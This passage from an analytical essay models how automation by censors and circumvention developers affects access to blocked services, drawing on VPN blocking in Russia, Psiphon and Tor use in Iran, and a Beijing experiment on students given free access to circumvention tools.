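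| | *D* (days) | *R* (days) | Access lost | Outages per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side automates | 300 | 60 | 13% | 1 |
| Only the censor gets ten times faster | 30 | 60 | 53% | 4 |
| Only the developers get ten times faster | 300 | 6 | 2% | 1 |
| Both get ten times faster | 30 | 6 | 13% | 10 |

If censors and circumvention developers both become ten times faster, users lose the same total access, but in ten short outages a year instead of one long one.

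Shadowsocks is a rough real example. It worked in China for about 14 months until a new filter began blocking it in November 2021, and the first fix took about ten weeks. Even if every user had lost access for all ten weeks, that would have been about 14% of the combined period. The true loss was smaller because the filter covered only certain hosting companies.

### Data and budgets against the cost of mistakes

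The main argument that automation favours censors is that they have more traffic to train classifiers on, and more money and staff. Fan (2026), in *GFW Technical Review 14*, suggests that the Great Firewall might even let some proxies through to collect more examples. Censors also benefit from controlling the network. In TechRadar's *Russia's battle against VPNs is entering a new phase* (2026), Sarkis Darbinyan, a lawyer at RKS Global, calls Roskomnadzor a "super-regulator" because a decree of October 2025 lets it block services directly instead of relying on operators. The Anti-Corruption Foundation advises against assuming that any single company can sustain a centralised arms race permanently.

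Other writers expect the tools to stay ahead because a user needs only one working route, while a censor has to find and block them all without disrupting too much else. Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) describes its network of volunteer relays as a moving target with no single point of failure. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet freedom campaigner, told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that Russia could end up blocking the whole internet but would then struggle to sell oil or buy drones. According to the news site ABN 24, the IT specialist Eldar Murtazin said in November 2026 that Russia was unlikely to block VPNs completely without switching off the internet.

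Fan adds that developers can often respond to a new block within weeks, while the state may need years of research, funding applications and testing to produce a new blocking method. AI could shorten the research and testing, though it would do less to speed up the funding applications. This would help the censor more than the developers, because the censor has more delay to remove.

Neither argument is conclusive. A censor can limit collateral damage by targeting its filter narrowly, as China did in 2021, and it doesn't have to block every VPN if blocking most of them stops most people. But the censor's data is less useful if developers keep many different tools in use. Fan warns that much of the Chinese community now relies on one combination of software, VLESS with Reality, so a single breakthrough in detection could cut off most users at once. That would raise *L* in the model.

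A third group of writers thinks politics and money matter more than either side's technology. Kolomychenko argues that the Kremlin created mass demand for VPNs by blocking popular services, and expects the struggle to become less urgent once the Kremlin's priorities change. Fan thinks pursuing the people who run proxy services can be a better use of the Chinese state's money than improving the firewall.

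### More blocking and more users in Russia

By mid-January 2026 Roskomnadzor had restricted 439 VPN services, 70% more than in October 2025, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor restricted access to 439 VPN services in Russia* (2026), which cites Kommersant. That implies about 258 in October. Lantern reports 469 for February.

VPN use also grew. The active audience of the five largest services rose from 247,000 to more than 6 million, according to www1.ru, which doesn't give the period. Kolomychenko reports more than 9 million VPN downloads in March 2026. Instagram and YouTube, both blocked, were still among Russia's most popular sites.

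These figures show that blocking hadn't stopped mass use by then, but they don't measure how well it worked. Customers of a blocked service may move to another, so the number of blocked services and the number of users can rise together. Downloads can rise because blocking works, if people have to install a second or third app. Some services lost most of their users. Windscribe recorded a drop of almost 90% in its Russian traffic in January 2026, according to TechRadar. Kolomychenko says that many foreign VPNs designed for privacy stopped working reliably, and that developers, many of them Russian emigrants, built new ones to get round the blocks.

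The blocking became more aggressive later in the year. In August, Russia restricted addresses belonging to several large hosting companies, which disrupted more than 20 popular VPNs, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. Some VPNs had posed as company networks to get onto the list that protects such networks from accidental blocking. Ten services reported tighter restrictions in the week after September's parliamentary elections, and one had to replace eight servers in five days, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). Alexey Kozlyuk, head of the industry group VPN Guild, said the timing was predictable and saw the restrictions as part of a campaign that had begun in August, according to InternetUA.

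The strongest evidence for faster detection comes from November. *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million chat messages from VPN administrators over 15 months. On 5 November one administrator lost 19 addresses in a minute, and some new addresses stopped working after about three minutes. Many servers became reachable again on 7 November, but the restrictions returned a day later.

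Another administrator's four servers had lasted more than a year, about 40 days, about 40 days and four days. If it takes a day to replace a server and users have no alternative, the model gives these losses of access:

| Server works for | Access lost |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.3% |
| 40 days | 2.4% |
| 4 days | 20% |
| 3 minutes | Nearly 100% |

Faster detection therefore matters little to users until detecting a server takes almost as little time as replacing it. But the four servers' lifetimes don't show a steady trend. All four blocks fell within six weeks, so some of the servers must have run at the same time, and their ages when blocked depend partly on when the administrator set them up.

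The speed-up coincided with news that Roskomnadzor had finished its machine learning filter. Antipov says there is no direct evidence that the filter caused it. A censor with a list of suspicious hosting ranges could also block a new address within minutes, without analysing its traffic. The messages came from one professional community, and the study included no network measurements. The biggest peak in complaints, on 15 August, apparently came from a cooling failure at a foreign data centre.

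In late November, the research project Red Atlas found broken connections to foreign servers in one part of the mobile operator MTS's network. The affected servers included some that the content network Akamai uses to deliver Apple and Microsoft sites, which gives a reason to doubt that collateral damage will restrain Russia. Another part of MTS's network and the operator MegaFon had no such problem, so this may have been a local trial or a mistake.

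### Psiphon and Tor in Iran

User numbers in Iran changed even more sharply, mostly because of decisions to close or reopen the network. According to a summary by Lantern, Psiphon kept about 1.5 million users during the June 2025 shutdown, roughly a third of its normal number. It gained 500,000 in the first week of January 2026, as restrictions tightened before the next shutdown, according to TechRadar's *Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak*.

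Psiphon counted more than 9.5 million daily users on 30 January, after some access had returned, about twice the normal level implied by the June figures. Around 200,000 people, mostly Iranians abroad, had signed up to run relays on spare phones and home connections. Their relays carried nearly half of Psiphon's traffic to Iran. These are Psiphon's own figures, published in an appeal for readers to run relays or pay for one. Madory gave a lower figure of more than four million for the period of partial access, but it may refer to a different day.

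Tor use followed a similar path. Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), a project that runs Snowflake's main server, reports that Tor use in Iran fell almost to zero during the January shutdown. Between 21 and 27 January the number of users on that server tripled, and use of obfs4 and WebTunnel, another Tor disguise, also rose above its level before the shutdown. The number of Snowflake users gradually fell in February, until the war brought another shutdown at the end of the month.

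Snowflake's user counts can mislead anyone who studies one country at a time. The apparent number of American users fell and rose with Iran's shutdown, by more than the number of Iranian users did. The project thinks the likely cause is an error in matching IP addresses to countries, which would mean that many of the users counted as American were in Iran.

These changes support the view that politics matters most, at least in a crisis. No improvement in Psiphon's disguises could have produced the January rebound if the gateway had stayed closed. Even after it opened, people could reach blocked services only if some disguise still worked.

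### Who pays for the tools

Fan says that individuals or small teams built most of the major tools used in China in their spare time, with little funding. A project like this can end when one person quits. The original developer of Shadowsocks, known as clowwindy, stopped working on it in 2015 under pressure from the authorities. Donations pay for Snowflake's main server, while Psiphon combines volunteers' relays with a paid hosting service that costs users a few cents a day.

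Blocking also brings in paying customers. If each of the 6 million users of Russia's five largest VPNs paid $1 a month (a hypothetical price), the services would earn $72 million a year. Russia plans to spend about $260 million a year on traffic filtering, at the exchange rate TechRadar used. On those figures, the services could keep up only if they could counter each dollar of that spending for less than 28 cents. The comparison is rough, because the filtering budget covers more than VPNs, many users pay nothing, and a VPN company spends much of its income on servers and advertising.

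AI may help a small team most with tasks the team has too few people to do, such as writing tests or adapting a fix for several apps. The team still needs money for servers, and AI doesn't replace a developer whom the police have threatened.

### Free access for Chinese students

Even a circumvention tool that always works has little political effect if people don't use it to read censored news. Chen and Yang tested this in an experiment with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities between 2015 and 2017 (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2018).

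They set aside 331 students who already used circumvention tools and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a fast one, which normally cost $25 a month. During the first four months, they also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. They sent these students newsletters about blocked websites for two months, then gave them four quizzes over the next two. The quizzes paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the Chinese-language site of The New York Times.

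Only 55% of the students who received access and nothing else activated the circumvention tool, while 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated that account within a week. Active users of the tool spent more of their time on Google, YouTube and social media, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

The newsletters did not visibly change how much students read, but the quizzes did. Students who had activated the tool averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the Times site while the quizzes ran, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of foreign news. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, since such small payments would hardly have overcome it.

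Reading the news changed what students thought. Those who read it reported 21% less trust in the central government than those who hadn't, and they expected slower economic growth. They were more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to report taking part in protests.

Information spread only modestly between roommates. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate how many students would know about the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore companies. In the simulation, giving everyone free access raised the share by only three percentage points, but combining access with encouragement raised it to 98%.

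The simulation assumes that the state wouldn't react, although giving everyone access would probably provoke a crackdown. Elite students in Beijing also differ from other Chinese people, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey. But the experiment still suggests that AI would do little to spread censored news in China if it only made proxies faster or harder to block.

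### How small obstacles keep most people out

A state can therefore control what most people read without stopping everyone. Chen and Yang cite Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, who finds that China uses "friction", such as slow connections, to put off people with little interest in blocked material. Someone who needs a foreign database for work will pay for a VPN and keep a spare, while someone who is only mildly curious will use a Chinese site instead. At the time of the experiment, surveys and estimates suggested that only around 3% to 5% of Chinese internet users or city residents regularly used circumvention tools.

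A state can even benefit from leaving some circumvention tools unblocked. Chen and Yang note that China temporarily cut off some cheaper VPNs during its legislature's annual meeting but left others working, presumably because businesses relied on them.

Friction also changes the model's result when both sides automate. Suppose that after each outage 20% of casual users and 1% of skilled users give up for good. With one outage a year, 80% of casual users and 99% of skilled users remain at the end of the year. With ten, 11% and 90% remain. The faster contest drives away most casual users, even though the average access lost while using the tool is the same in both cases.

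In practice, shorter outages would probably drive away fewer people each time, and some would come back. A tool can also hide outages by switching to another disguise automatically, as Psiphon does. This suggests developers should first use any gains from AI to make repairs that users don't notice. Censors could use AI to reduce demand for the tools. If language models make it easy to remove posts that mention a censored event, fewer people will know there is anything to look for.

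Friction is less effective when a government blocks services that people already use every day. Russia did this, which gave many people a reason to learn how to use a VPN. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014. William Hobbs and Roberts, whom Chen and Yang cite, found that the block increased demand for circumvention tools and that many of the new users then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

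### How to detect an effect of AI

A fall in VPN use after a censor installs a machine learning filter wouldn't show that the filter caused the fall. In Russia, several other things changed between October 2025 and November 2026. Roskomnadzor gained new powers, Apple removed VPN apps, major websites began turning VPN users away, and an election took place. The war also led to mobile shutdowns. The state planned to spend more on filtering, which could speed up blocking even with the old software.

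Researchers could separate some of these causes by measuring *D* directly. Every week they would set up identical new proxies on unused addresses at several hosting companies and connect to them through different Russian operators. Next to each proxy they would run a control server carrying a similar amount of ordinary web traffic. If the proxies' lifetime fell from 40 days to four while the control servers' fell from 40 to 20, address blocking could explain a twofold drop. The remaining fivefold drop would have to come from something that distinguishes the proxies' traffic. New laws and app removals wouldn't affect this test, and researchers could exclude days with shutdowns.

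The test still wouldn't prove that the censor used machine learning, since an engineer might have written a better rule. The test would be stronger if the proxies used several unpublished disguises and researchers knew when the new filter reached each region. If proxy lifetimes then fell in each region as the filter arrived, and the censor hadn't added equipment, that would be good evidence that the filter was responsible.

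Researchers can use public code repositories and user reports to measure how long developers take to release a working fix after a confirmed block. They could then compare how this time changed in projects that adopted coding agents and in projects that didn't. They would need to account for funding, because a project with a new grant may both hire more programmers and buy better AI tools.

The share of users lost is harder to measure. Providers know how many people connect to their own service, but not whether those who stopped connecting switched to a rival or gave up. Repeated surveys of the same people would help, although some will be afraid to answer honestly. To express the balance between censors and circumvention tools in dollars, researchers would also need to know what each side spent on each improvement, and budgets like Russia's don't list filtering costs in that much detail.
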